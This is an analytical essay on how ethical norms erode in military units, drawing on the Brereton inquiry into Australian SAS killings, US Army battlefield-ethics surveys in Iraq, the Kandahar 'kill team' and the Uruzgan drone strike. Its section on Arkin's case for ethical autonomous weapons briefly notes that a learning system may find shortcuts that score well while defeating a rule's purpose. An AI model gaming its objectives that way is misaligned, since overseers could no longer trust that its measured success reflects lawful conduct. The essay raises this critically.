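Officers were often absent at Abu Ghraib, but in Afghanistan the junior officer commanding an SAS troop, which contained several patrols, usually went on the mission. He watched from a distance while the patrol commanders ran events in the compound. He was on his first tour with the task group, and the patrol commanders were far more experienced. Sergeants and corporals had also helped decide which officers the regiment selected. Other soldiers ostracised officers who tried to regain control, and those officers' superiors often failed to support them. Non-commissioned officers nominated one squadron commander who insisted on proper standards as "Cock of the Year". No relevant misconduct has emerged from his time in command.

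The Australian Department of Defence (2024) describes a subculture of elitism and deviation from acceptable standards that was "normalised over time" and passed on to junior soldiers. According to the IGADF report, some soldiers took the word "special" to mean that the ordinary rules did not apply to them. Brereton also blamed those in the regiment who had encouraged a "warrior culture" and failed to restrain the sergeants and corporals who spread it.

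Brereton was more lenient towards commanders in Afghanistan. He found no evidence that anyone from troop commander upwards had known of the killings or been recklessly indifferent to them, and he did not think they had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or detect them. He held troop, squadron and task group commanders morally responsible for what happened under their command, but did not extend this responsibility to higher headquarters. The Canberra Times described the report as absolving the defence hierarchy.

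The report's own evidence gives grounds to challenge this finding. By late 2012 or 2013 some troop commanders, and possibly some squadron commanders, at least suspected that soldiers carried throwdowns, weapons to plant on bodies. That suspicion gave them a reason to doubt the soldiers' later reports. Brereton replied that these officers thought throwdowns were used to avoid awkward questions after lawful shootings, and that few people at the time could have imagined elite soldiers murdering prisoners. He also warned against hindsight. Searching the soldiers' equipment might have turned up a rifle, but could easily have missed a pistol or a weapon picked up in the compound.

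His reply is convincing about what the officers knew but less so about what they should have done. He asked what a reasonably capable and careful officer of similar experience would have done in a similar operational environment. If officers in that environment have stopped questioning their men, an officer who asks nothing can look reasonable, so the test can become more lenient as the unit's norms drift. The squadron commander who insisted on standards had no known misconduct under him, which is some evidence that an officer could do more, although he may have been lucky, or misconduct may have gone unreported.

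The task group took its missions from the special forces command of the NATO-led coalition, and Joint Task Force 633, the Australian headquarters for the region, could not direct its daily operations. This lack of operational command was an argument for excusing higher headquarters, but the Australian military had accepted the arrangement, which Brereton criticised. He also found that senior headquarters had repeatedly ordered inquiries and that soldiers had lied to the investigators. Those lies can excuse a general for not knowing about a murder, but they do not explain why the military kept deploying the same small pool of soldiers. The military also never alerted ministers to the risk, and Brereton said that the responsibility lay with the military and not with the government.

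Another objection is that the military was investigating itself, since all but two of the people who worked on the inquiry were serving members. However, Brereton was a judge with legal independence, and the Inspector-General took no part. Military investigators may also have found it easier to win the trust of soldiers who disliked outsiders. But belonging to the military could still have affected how they judged senior officers, so Brereton's conclusions about responsibility deserve more scrutiny than his evidence about the patrols.

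### Home between tours

Six or more deployments were not uncommon for a member of the special forces. Policy required at least 12 months between deployments, but the military often granted waivers. Brereton thought the short gaps had reduced "the opportunity for the moral compass to reset". His view assumes that time at home corrects soldiers if they stay long enough. The incidents he found credible stretched from 2009 to the 2012–2013 rotation, and he thought the problems were worst in the later years, so any correction at home was too weak to stop them.

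Brereton gave two explanations for the misconduct that are in tension. One was that soldiers in Afghanistan were isolated from Australian norms and out of sight of the people who would normally have restrained them. The other was that the attitudes behind the misconduct had developed in the soldiers' home units in Australia. A task group commander received people from several units for a few months and had little chance to shape their culture, whereas SAS squadrons rotated through Afghanistan many times. He therefore assigned greater responsibility to the home units' commanders.

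His second explanation better accounts for what persisted after soldiers came home. A trooper back in Australia was still in his regiment, where the same patrol commanders could still decide his future. The regiment valued secrecy, and soldiers knew that if they talked they could lose their security clearance and therefore their job. Their families had never heard about the killings, so they could not object to them.

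Brereton found a consistent pattern of misconduct in at least two SAS squadrons but no such pattern in the 2nd Commando Regiment, whose soldiers served in the same task group. He attributed the difference to the commandos' officers, who had stayed in practical command of operations. If Afghanistan itself had been the main source of isolation, the commandos should have behaved much as the SAS did. The comparison is imperfect. Brereton admitted that he might have had less success in getting the commandos to talk, and they also did somewhat different work, often attacking in larger formations. On balance, the evidence suggests that the SAS regiment isolated its soldiers more than Afghanistan did, while the war gave them the opportunity to kill.

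This does not show that time at home has no effect. Many soldiers had less of it than the policy required, and most members of the special forces deployed repeatedly without committing war crimes. The practice may also have persisted partly because the same few men returned to Afghanistan. But they were teaching it to newcomers, and a norm passed on this way can outlast the people who started it. Decompression, a short supervised stop on the way home, would not have changed who ran the patrols.

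### How the killings came to light

Australia's operation ended in 2014, and soldiers who had served in it had more time to reflect. Rumours of war crimes were circulating by 2015 at the latest. That year Major General Jeffrey Sengelman, who commanded the special forces, asked the sociologist Samantha Crompvoets to study how his command worked with the rest of the military and government. (Australian Defence Magazine (2020) credits the commission to General Angus Campbell, then Chief of Army, but the more detailed IGADF account names Sengelman.)

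Some of the people Crompvoets interviewed told her about killings, and she described their accounts in a seven-page report of January 2016. They included competitions over body counts, names added to a target list after the people had died, and soldiers slitting the throats of two 14-year-old boys. None of her informants admitted taking part, and only one said they had seen events first-hand. She did not record these conversations, and some informants would speak only by telephone and anonymously because they feared for their safety or careers. Her research established that people in and around the special forces were telling such stories, but it could not establish that the stories were true.

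Sengelman also invited everyone in his command to write to him about unacceptable behaviour. He received 209 letters and told Brereton that none contained evidence of a crime. He took his concerns and Crompvoets's work to Campbell, who in March 2016 asked the Inspector-General to investigate. In his request, Campbell mentioned the "cultural normalisation of deviance" in the special forces, echoing Vaughan's term for what had happened at NASA.

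Crompvoets noted that stories like those she had heard had appeared in the press over the previous decade but quickly disappeared. The ABC, Australia's national broadcaster, published more allegations in its *Afghan Files*, and the journalist Chris Masters drew further attention to the inquiry with his book *No Front Line* in October 2017. Footage from soldiers' helmet cameras exposed at least one apparent war crime, much as guards' photographs had exposed abuse at Abu Ghraib.

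Even then, most of the soldiers Brereton's team first sampled denied having heard even a rumour. Some witnesses used their army training in resisting interrogation. Brereton could compel people to answer, but the law prevented prosecutors from using those answers against them, a protection he thought essential. Witnesses often did not tell the full story until after a second interview, when they had begun to trust the investigators.

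No one inside the task group is known to have stopped the killings. The last incidents that Brereton found credible date from 2012–2013, years before his inquiry. The end of the deployment then removed the opportunity for more, because the soldiers no longer took prisoners. In 2020 he wrote that influential veterans of Afghanistan were still obstructing efforts to restore a culture in which soldiers regarded such conduct as wholly wrong. The Canberra Times reported that the Chief of Army would disband one of the SAS subunits involved and later form a new one with a different name and command structure. This remedy fits Brereton's view that the problem lay in the home unit.

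### The courts

Brereton did not publicly name the people he implicated. The best-known accused soldier is Ben Roberts-Smith, a former SAS corporal who holds the Victoria Cross, Australia's highest award for bravery. He sued over media reports that he had committed war crimes. In 2023 a judge found that the allegations were substantially true and that he had killed several unarmed Afghans, according to Report's *Top Australian soldier charged with war crimes to remain in jail* (2026), which relays BBC coverage. This was a civil finding on the balance of probabilities. He lost his appeal in 2025, according to the Greek news site LiFO's *Ο πιο παρασημοφορημένος εν ζωή στρατιώτης της χώρας κατηγορείται για εγκλήματα πολέμου* (2026).

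Police arrested Ben Roberts-Smith in April 2026. The Associated Press's *Decorated Australian veteran remains behind bars on Afghan war crime charges* (2026) lists two counts of war crime murder and three of aiding or abetting it, over five deaths in three villages in April 2009, September 2012 and October 2012. Prosecutors allege that he ordered a junior soldier to shoot a prisoner as a blooding in 2009 and that someone placed a radio beside a body in 2012, according to Meta.mk's *Пет обвиненија за убиство, австралискиот војник Бен Робертс-Смит се суди*, a Macedonian summary of BBC reporting. If a court accepts these claims, they will be evidence that similar methods were used on tours more than three years apart. Roberts-Smith denies them all. "I didn't bloody murder anyone," he said in an interview reported in The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026)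 on 22 October.

Australians had honoured Ben Roberts-Smith for bravery in battle long before the allegations against him became public in 2018. His medals and uniform were still on display at the Australian War Memorial in August 2026, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ben Roberts-Smith* (2026).

By April 2026 the Office of the Special Investigator, which the government set up to investigate the alleged crimes, had charged only one other person. Its investigators work 9,000 kilometres from Afghanistan, without access to the places where people died. As of late October 2026, no conviction for any of the killings had been reported. Some of those who took part may never face trial, because their testimony to Brereton cannot be used against them.

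## The US Army's surveys of battlefield ethics in Iraq

In 2006 a US Army team surveyed combat troops in Iraq about their conduct. Unlike the units Brereton investigated, these troops had not been singled out for suspicion. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour.

The Army had been sending Mental Health Advisory Teams to Iraq since 2003, mainly to study stress. The commanding general there asked the fourth team to look at ethics as well. It worked in Iraq from 28 August to 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines and held group discussions.

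The Army chose units that had seen the most combat, Jelinek reported for the Associated Press in *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (2007). *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (U.S. Army Office of the Surgeon General, 2008) describes the sampling more fully in its report on the next round, which used almost the same method. Local commanders and medical staff picked the companies and the soldiers, often from whichever platoon was free that day. The results therefore describe front-line troops and cannot be used to estimate a rate for the whole force.

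The questionnaire was anonymous. Its ethics questions covered soldiers' attitudes to civilians and insurgents, their own conduct, their willingness to report others, and their training. The team and other military experts wrote these questions for the survey, and nobody had tested them against an independent measure of conduct.

### What the troops admitted

Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that all noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. In each group, 17% thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 41% of soldiers and 44% of marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life. About 10% admitted unnecessarily hitting or kicking a civilian or damaging property.

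In the survey, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. The scale had five points, so some of them probably chose the middle one rather than disagreeing. The figure for soldiers is also in doubt, because it implies that 55% would have reported the comrade, whereas *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44% for the same survey and does not explain the difference.

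Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, told reporters that good leadership kept troops from acting on such thoughts. "They're not torturing the people," she said (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). The survey could not support this because it did not ask troops whether they had tortured anyone. Its questions about conduct covered insults, property damage, blows and the rules of engagement, which govern when soldiers may use force. A tenth of the troops had also admitted to some form of misconduct.

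Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, blamed the government instead, saying its equivocation about torture had encouraged troops to think cruelty was acceptable. If so, the attitudes came more from policy than from drift. The inquiries into Abu Ghraib make this plausible, but the survey team did not ask soldiers where their views came from.

General David Petraeus, then the commander in Iraq, responded to the 2006 survey in May 2007 with a letter urging his troops to respect human dignity. The next survey, that September and October, found little sign that the letter had changed their conduct. The researchers analysed answers from 2,195 soldiers and adjusted for sex, rank and months in Iraq. For a junior male soldier nine months into his tour, the estimated probability of having insulted civilians went from 34.6% in 2006 to 33.0%. The probability of having damaged property unnecessarily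 went from 10.9% to 13.6%, and of having hit or kicked civilians from 5.3% to 6.1%. All three changes were small enough to be due to chance. Fewer soldiers said their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission (7.4%, down from 10.0%), but willingness to report comrades stayed the same or fell.

Soldiers in 2007 rated their ethics training as better than soldiers had the year before, but their conduct had barely changed. Soldiers' approval of their training is therefore poor evidence that it works. The Army sent more teams to Iraq and Afghanistan in later years, but Warner and colleagues used ethics results only from 2006 and 2007.

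### Combat, anger and mental health

In 2006, troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. The ratio was similar for troops who had seen heavy combat and for those who screened positive for a mental health problem. Troops who had lost a member of their team also committed more violations.

The 2007 team confirmed the link with mental health. Among soldiers who spent equal time outside their bases, 19.1% of those with signs of depression, anxiety or acute stress had damaged property unnecessarily, compared with 9.9% of the rest. But soldiers who spend equal time outside a base can see very different amounts of fighting. Warner and colleagues accounted for combat itself, using answers from 421 soldiers in one brigade in 2008. They calculated odds ratios, which compare the odds of misconduct in two groups and equal 1 when there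 is no difference. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the odds ratio for mistreating civilians or their property was 4.22, but it fell to 1.00 after they adjusted for combat, depression, time outside the base and personal background.

Combat remained a clear predictor, with each additional point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences multiplying the odds of mistreatment by about 1.07, so a soldier ten points higher had roughly double the odds. The finding on mental health is less secure, because only 28 soldiers in the sample admitted mistreatment. Depression still had an adjusted odds ratio of 2.88, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The study gives good reason to doubt that PTSD by itself explains misconduct, but it does not justify dismissing mental health altogether.

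Combat does not fully explain the misconduct. Soldiers reported less combat in 2007 than in 2006, with the adjusted share who had come under attack or ambush falling from 66.2% to 52.2%, yet misconduct did not fall. Losses may have mattered more than firefights, since the unadjusted share who knew someone seriously injured or killed rose from 65.9% to 72.1%. Units may also have formed habits that outlasted the heaviest fighting. The surveys cannot separate these explanations.

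The evidence on long tours suggests the same conclusion, but less directly. The 2007 team estimated that nearly three times as many soldiers would have mental health problems in month 15 as in month one. It called deployment length a risk factor for most of the outcomes it studied, though unethical behaviour declined in the last four months. Worry about separation from family predicted mental health problems more strongly than any other everyday concern.

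Soldiers on repeated tours had lower morale, more mental health problems and more trouble with their work. The 2007 team's summary does not list misconduct among these problems. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers* relayed a stronger reading of the 2006 survey from The New York Times, that repeated and extended tours made troops more likely to lash out at civilians. Stress and anger might well link repeated tours to misconduct, but that is an inference.

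The 2006 team considered good sergeants and corporals the key to their troops' mental health. It also found that over a quarter of soldiers and a third of marines did not agree that their leaders had made it clear that troops should not mistreat civilians. These responses are a warning about unit climate, though Harben's summary gives no figure for how much good leadership reduced misconduct.

### Why the surveys cannot show drift

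These surveys were cross-sectional, so they recorded each soldier's answers only once. The 2007 team could compare soldiers in their second month of deployment with soldiers in their eleventh, but these were different people, often from different units. A soldier's company accounted for 45% of the variation in combat experiences. If soldiers in their eleventh month behaved worse, their standards might have slipped, or their companies might have had a harder area from the start.

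The answers about conduct are also hard to interpret because, according to Warner and colleagues, soldiers in 2007 reported what they had done since their deployment began. A soldier in month 11 has had more time to kick somebody than a soldier in month two, so the share admitting it would rise even if nobody's standards changed. The improvement in the last four months is odd because soldiers who had kicked somebody earlier in their tours should still have reported it. Soldiers near the end of their tours must have differed from those in the middle, or have been less likely to remember or admit what they had done.

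The surveys' wording could also hide drift. The team asked about blows and damage "when it was not necessary", which left soldiers to decide what was necessary. Warner and colleagues defend this wording as a way to encourage honest answers. But a soldier who has come to see kicking a suspect as part of the job can truthfully answer that he has never done it unnecessarily.

Willingness to report is a better indicator, since it shows what a soldier would tolerate now. Paul Bliese, an Army researcher, told Warner and colleagues that in the 2007 data, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer were less willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian. Either drift or differences between units would produce that pattern. To show drift, researchers would have to survey the same soldiers, or at least the same units, several times from before they left until after they came home. This is hard to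 do with anonymous surveys, because researchers cannot match a soldier's later answers to his earlier ones.

### Teaching ethics during a deployment

After the 2007 survey showed no improvement, the general commanding an American division in Iraq ordered an ethics programme for all his troops. Soldiers had said slide briefings did not work and that they wanted to hear from their own leaders. Senior leaders therefore taught the leaders below them, who taught the next level down, until everyone had taken part. Soldiers who served together met in small groups to watch clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discuss looting, killing civilians and reporting violations. Each session took 60 to 90 minutes.

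Warner and colleagues assessed the programme in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers on a 15-month tour. Their pre-training data came from 397 of these soldiers, who answered the 2007 survey three to four months into the tour. The training took place seven to eight months into the tour. Three to four months after the training, the researchers selected 500 soldiers at random, of whom 421 agreed to answer. The first sample was also random within each company, unlike most of the 2007 survey.

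| Soldiers who said they… | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| insulted or cursed noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| saw a unit member mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| would report a unit member for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
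| would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance, but the other changes in the table are statistically significant and large for such a short session. After the training, more than a third of soldiers still did not agree that they would report the killing of an innocent person.

The whole division received the training, so there was no untrained brigade to compare with this one. Warner and colleagues argue that misconduct would have risen over time without the training, because it rises with combat and the second group had seen somewhat more of it. The way combat was counted weakens this argument. Soldiers in both groups reported events since the start of their deployment, and the second group had been in Iraq about three times as long, yet 51% of them had come under attack or ambush, against 50% of the first group. The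 months before the second survey may therefore have been quieter, which could have reduced misconduct. The second survey also took place 10 to 12 months into the tour, close to when the 2007 team had seen conduct improve without this programme.

The other main weakness is that the surveys relied on self-report. Leaders had taught these soldiers the right answers and shown them the earlier survey results on misconduct and reporting. Warner and colleagues think it unlikely that soldiers were saying what others wanted to hear, because both surveys were anonymous, went into a locked box and came months after the training. Anonymity protects soldiers from punishment, but it does not stop them from giving the answers they have learned are correct. Soldiers also reported seeing less mistreatment by others, which is slightly better evidence because admitting to it did not incriminate them. The researchers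 did not check these answers against complaints from Iraqis or criminal investigations.

The training most likely changed what soldiers thought their unit expected, but it is less certain how much it changed their conduct. Warner and colleagues credit the leaders' discussions more than the film clips, which suggests that a unit can correct its ethical climate without outside contact if its leaders still hold the original norm. In the Australian SAS, some of the patrol commanders who would have led such discussions were ordering the killings.

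### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the 2006 survey. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep to the laws of war in combat, even with training. He argues that armed robots could eventually do better, which would only require them to break those laws less often than soldiers do.

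Several of Arkin's reasons relate to the survey's findings. A machine need not feel the fear or anger that makes soldiers lash out. It need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It could also watch the soldiers around it and report what they did, since it would lack the loyalty that keeps comrades silent. He adds that robots may have better sensors, combine information faster and avoid the human habit of ignoring facts that contradict expectations. He thinks this habit contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

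The survey supports only part of this argument. It shows that soldiers fall short, but not how a machine would perform. Most of the misconduct it measured was insults, blows and damaged property, whereas Arkin is concerned with machines that choose and attack targets. The later training study is also some evidence against his view that training cannot do enough, if the soldiers answered truthfully.

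The larger problem is that drift does not need strong emotion. NASA's engineers were calm when they accepted damaged seals, and the killings Brereton judged credible did not happen in the heat of battle. One advantage of a robot without loyalty is that it might have reported those killings. But its reports would help only if they reached somebody willing to act, and it was not enough that the Red Cross's warnings about Abu Ghraib reached the Army.

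Removing emotion also does not prevent bad orders. Arkin's design would confine a robot to actions that the laws of war allow, so in principle it could refuse an unlawful command. But whoever sets those limits can loosen them, as officials loosened the rules on interrogation, and the robot would have no conscience that might lead it to refuse.

Feedback can mislead a machine as well. If engineers judged a robot by reports like the false ones from Uruzgan, they would mark unlawful killings as successes. A learning system may also find shortcuts that score well but defeat the rule's purpose. Arkin's list of unsolved problems includes how a robot should adapt its ethical constraints after a violation. If it can adapt them, somebody has to make sure they only get stricter.

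Human Rights Watch and other groups want a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin replies that a ban is premature and probably unenforceable, and notes that a pope banned the crossbow in 1139 without success. He points out that Human Rights Watch had itself argued for a moral duty to use precision-guided weapons in cities. He argues that there might be a similar duty to use robots if they spared more civilians than soldiers did. His argument is consistent, but it depends on a result that nobody has yet shown. Arkin partly concedes this by supporting a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

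Critics also ask who would answer for a robot's war crime. Arkin replies that a machine is not a moral agent, so responsibility must always lie with people, whether scientists, manufacturers, policymakers, commanders or soldiers. This principle is hard to apply if a system has changed since its designers tested it, because each of them can say that the machine that fired was not the one they approved.

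He lists further objections, including that robots could make it easier to start wars, that armies may not want machines able to refuse orders, and that having robots in a squad could damage trust among its soldiers. The last objection applies to his own proposal, because soldiers who know a robot will report them may leave it behind.

Arkin limits his claim to what he calls bounded morality, meaning narrow situations in which a robot would not need a person's full moral judgement. He expects such robots, after long development, to suit wars between states rather than the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time. But the survey he relies on for evidence of human failure came from Iraq, where troops were fighting insurgents who lived among civilians, and he does not yet propose using robots in that kind of war.

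## Contact with home: a Kandahar platoon, drone crews and decompression programmes

Arkin wanted to avoid soldiers' weaknesses by sending machines in their place. More people hope that soldiers' ties to family and civilian society will keep them restrained in war, or restore their restraint when they return home. Brereton shared this hope, arguing that short gaps between tours left Australian soldiers too little time to recover their moral bearings.

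The American sociologist Morris Janowitz gave the idea its best-known form in *The Professional Soldier* (1960), a study of career officers. He thought officers accept civilian control partly because they share civilian values, and that they need to remain part of civilian society to keep sharing them. Three years earlier, the political scientist Samuel Huntington had argued that a country controls its army best by leaving officers in a separate professional world with its own code, a separation Janowitz considered dangerous. Janowitz also expected armies to become more like police forces, always ready to act but committed to using as little force as possible.

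Janowitz was mainly concerned with whether officers would obey elected governments, so applying his claim to a corporal guarding a prisoner stretches it. His earlier research also gives some reason for doubt. In 1948 he and Edward Shils used interviews with captured German soldiers to explain why the German army had kept fighting when it was losing. They concluded that most of the men fought out of loyalty to the few comrades around them, and that political beliefs mattered much less. That kind of loyalty might also outweigh the morals of a soldier's family.

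Home could restrain soldiers in four ways. A soldier who keeps talking to people who hold the original norm may be less likely to lose sight of it. Somebody at home could learn of abuse and object to it or report it. Rest at home might leave a soldier less angry and less likely to lash out. And a soldier might hold back because he expects people whose opinion he values to judge him when he returns.

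These mechanisms work under different conditions. An outside witness helps only if they find out what happened on the deployment. Expected judgment can restrain a soldier whose family knows nothing, as long as he thinks they will find out and disapprove. Rest could help even if his family would have approved of what he did.

### The platoon in Kandahar

In 2010 soldiers in one platoon of the US Army's 5th Stryker Brigade murdered three Afghan civilians in Kandahar province, on 15 January, 22 February and 2 May. They staged the killings to look like combat, according to HeraldNet's *Army denies clemency in 2010 ‘thrill kill’ case*. The central figure, Staff Sergeant Calvin Gibbs, was an experienced squad leader who had joined the platoon late in 2009. He collected fingers from the dead. A court-martial sentenced him to life in prison in November 2011.

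Specialist Adam Winfield, a junior soldier in the platoon, told his father about Gibbs in Facebook messages. In January he complained that Gibbs had given him extra duty for leaving a vehicle hatch unlocked, while Gibbs, the "golden child of the platoon", could get away with murder (KPBS, 2010). On 14 February he wrote that soldiers had killed a civilian, planned to kill more and had threatened him to keep him quiet, according to CBS News' *Army Looks Into Plot Warning from Soldier's Dad*. Captiva Sanibel's *Soldier from Cape Coral charged in Afghan killing kept in solitary* (2010) quotes a message in which he described the dead man as "some innocent guy about my age just farming".

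Winfield's messages are good evidence of norm drift because he wrote them before anyone had accused him. He told his father that the murder was an open secret in the platoon and that nobody seemed to think it was a big deal, according to Transcend's *Everyone Just Wants to Kill People at any Cost* (2010). Johnson (2011) reported in *Judge*, an Associated Press story, that other soldiers also urged him to "get one" of his own. This pressure resembles the blooding of junior soldiers in the Australian patrols. The messages suggest that Winfield could see no one near him who would object, though one frightened soldier's impression can't establish what every member of the platoon thought.

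His father, Christopher Winfield, a former Marine, believed him and began making calls the same day. He called the brigade's home base in Washington state four times, and also the Department of Defense, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soldier pleads guilty to manslaughter in Afghan’s killing* (2011). His phone records include a 12-minute conversation with the base's command center. Staff Sergeant Beck, who took that call, did not report it or write it in the duty log. He told Army investigators that no standard procedure covered telephone reports of misconduct from unofficial sources, according to HeraldNet's *Soldier's dad reported plot, staff sergeant says*. Beck advised the father that his son should tell his chain of command, and assured him that no chain of command in the Army would allow such things. The son was too afraid to tell them, and later said that Gibbs had threatened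 to kill him and make it look as though he had stepped on a bomb.

The Army disputed part of the family's account, saying that the parents had never called its inspector general or left a message with the base's criminal investigators, according to Good Morning America (2010). But it acknowledged the long conversation with the command center. Even if the parents were wrong about which offices they reached, a soldier on duty heard the warning and did not pass it on.

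The second victim died eight days after that call. On 2 May, Gibbs, Winfield and another soldier took part in killing the third victim, a cleric. Winfield pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter for failing to stop the others, and a military judge sentenced him to three years in prison, according to JURIST's *Whistleblower soldier pleads guilty in Afghan civilian death* (2011).

Contact with home reminded Winfield of the norm, or at least confirmed it, but he was still on the patrol that killed the cleric. Fear explains this better than a change in his values. He lived among armed men who had threatened him, and the one time he sought outside help, he was advised to report to the people he feared. His father did everything an outside witness could be expected to do, but the Army had no dependable way to get a parent's phone call to an investigator, and Beck assumed from the start that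 what the father described could not be happening.

Three days after the cleric's death, Afghan elders also complained to Army officers that he had been unarmed and that the soldiers had set up the shooting. A photojournalist travelling with the platoon recorded its lieutenant telling villagers that the cleric had acted aggressively and that the platoon did not shoot people at random.

The investigation began after Private Justin Stoner complained that other soldiers were smoking hashish in his room. Members of the platoon beat him for complaining, and he then told investigators about the killings as well. Stoner's report, like Joseph Darby's at Abu Ghraib, came from inside the unit and reached people who could make arrests.

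Some members of the platoon saw things differently once they were home. In Docuseek's *The Kill Team*, a documentary about the case, one soldier says that it would scare him if someone handed him a human finger now, but that over there it was just combat. His remark only weakly supports the idea that returning home restores a norm, because by then the Army had charged several of his comrades and the killings were notorious. He was also no longer living with Gibbs, and that alone might have changed his view.

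### The brigade commander

The Army also examined whether the brigade's commander, Colonel Harry Tunnell, had contributed to the killings. Brigadier General Stephen Twitty's inquiry criticised Tunnell for rejecting the Army's strategy of protecting the population and adopting the motto "search and destroy", according to a news article reposted by the blog Press Panorama (2011). The inquiry found no "causal relation" between his aggressive leadership and the murders. UPI's *Army* (2011) adds that his disagreement with the strategy confused his senior officers and that he nearly lost his command twice because of it.

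The inquiry was harsher about how he ran the brigade. It found that he neglected routine matters such as command inspections and drug tests, and that this "may have helped create an environment in which misconduct could occur" (quoted in Military Times, *Report blames lapses on Stryker commander*, 2013). That is consistent with finding no causal relation if Twitty meant that nothing Tunnell said or did led directly to a murder. Neglecting the drug tests may have been the more serious lapse, because drug use eventually led investigators to the killers and regular testing might have brought them to the platoon sooner.

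Tunnell's influence can't explain why this platoon turned to murder. He commanded about 4,000 soldiers, all under the same motto, and the Army charged five of them with murdering civilians. Gibbs's example influenced the killings much more directly. Tunnell probably contributed more through his neglect, which made it less likely that anyone outside the platoon would notice.

### Fighting from Nevada

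Winfield could reach his family only by message, but the crews of American drones over Afghanistan worked at bases in the United States and could go home after a shift. If everyday contact with civilian life prevents a permissive unit climate, these crews should not have had one.

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team was searching a village in Uruzgan province for a Taliban explosives factory when three vehicles appeared some kilometres away. A Predator drone followed them for about three and a half hours. Its crew, at Creech Air Force Base near Las Vegas, described what they saw to an air controller on the ground with the team. Army helicopters then destroyed the vehicles. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians, and the attack killed up to 23 of them and injured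 12. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, notes that village elders named 23 dead while American investigators identified only 15 or 16. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together at night for safety.

The military recorded the crew's conversation, which makes the strike unusually good evidence about a working climate. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs that night from the recording and the investigation's interviews. Image analysts in Florida, called screeners, were watching the same video. When they reported a child near one of the vehicles, the drone's sensor operator swore and said he doubted there would be children out at that hour. The pilot asked why the screeners were so quick to report children and so slow to report rifles.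 He passed the sighting to the ground controller as "possible" children, and later described them as early teenagers. When the passengers stopped to pray, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. Nobody could see rifles, but the crew supposed that the men had left them in the vehicles.

The vehicles eventually turned away from the village. A screener wrote to the crew that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from the American team to be circling round to attack it. The crew never passed her assessment to the ground controller. Another analyst later complained to investigators that the crew's "desire to engage targets gets in the way".

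Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US investigation, called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He found that they had ignored or downplayed information that the vehicles were not an attacking force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He also blamed two command posts in Afghanistan for failing to analyse the evidence and for waiting 12 hours to report likely civilian casualties. General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander, reprimanded four officers, admonished two more and asked the Air Force to investigate the crew. McHale found no breach of the laws of war or the rules of engagement.

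Holder thinks that verdict reveals a deeper problem, which is that the crew already wanted to strike and treated the rules as a list of conditions to meet, so they looked for weapons, adult men and hostile movement. Article 36, which campaigns for limits on weapons, published his study, but the recording supports much of this reading. He goes too far when he says that investigators never faulted the crew for their lack of interest in whether the passengers were fighters, since McHale criticised them for ignoring information, which comes close to that.

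One night's recording can't show whether the crew's standards had drifted, but it hints at how they might have. The sensor operator recalled a strike a couple of weeks earlier in which a crew had watched some men for hours without seeing a rifle. He said photographs of the bodies then showed that the men had been carrying weapons. He took this as a reason to doubt that men were unarmed when no weapons were visible, much as NASA's engineers had taken a safe return as a reason to accept damaged seals. McHale recommended banning the term "military-age males", which the crew habitually used, because it had come to imply that the men were hostile.

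The crew did not set out to kill civilians, which makes this very different from the Kandahar case. They believed they were protecting Americans on the ground, and the pilot told investigators that treating the vehicles as a threat had been "the most conservative call". He also worried less about the children because the decision to fire belonged to the commander in the village.

Living at home did not prevent this climate, and there is little sign that it caused it. The screeners also worked in the United States, and they were the most cautious people involved. People deployed to Afghanistan also disagreed about whether to strike. Colonel Gus Benton, a special forces commander at Bagram, pressed for a strike because he wrongly believed that the vehicles were still approaching the village. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer at Kandahar, advised that there were not enough grounds for one.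 Staff there agreed to have the vehicles stopped and searched, but the ground commander did not know this and cleared the helicopters to fire.

People's jobs predicted how cautious they were better than where they lived did. The screeners were responsible for identifying what was on the video, while the drone crew had a missile of their own and hoped to use it. The screeners, who were watching the same video, were therefore the colleagues most likely to correct the crew, but they could reach the ground controller only through the crew they disagreed with. A pilot's spouse could not have corrected the crew, because the work was secret and the families did not know what was happening.

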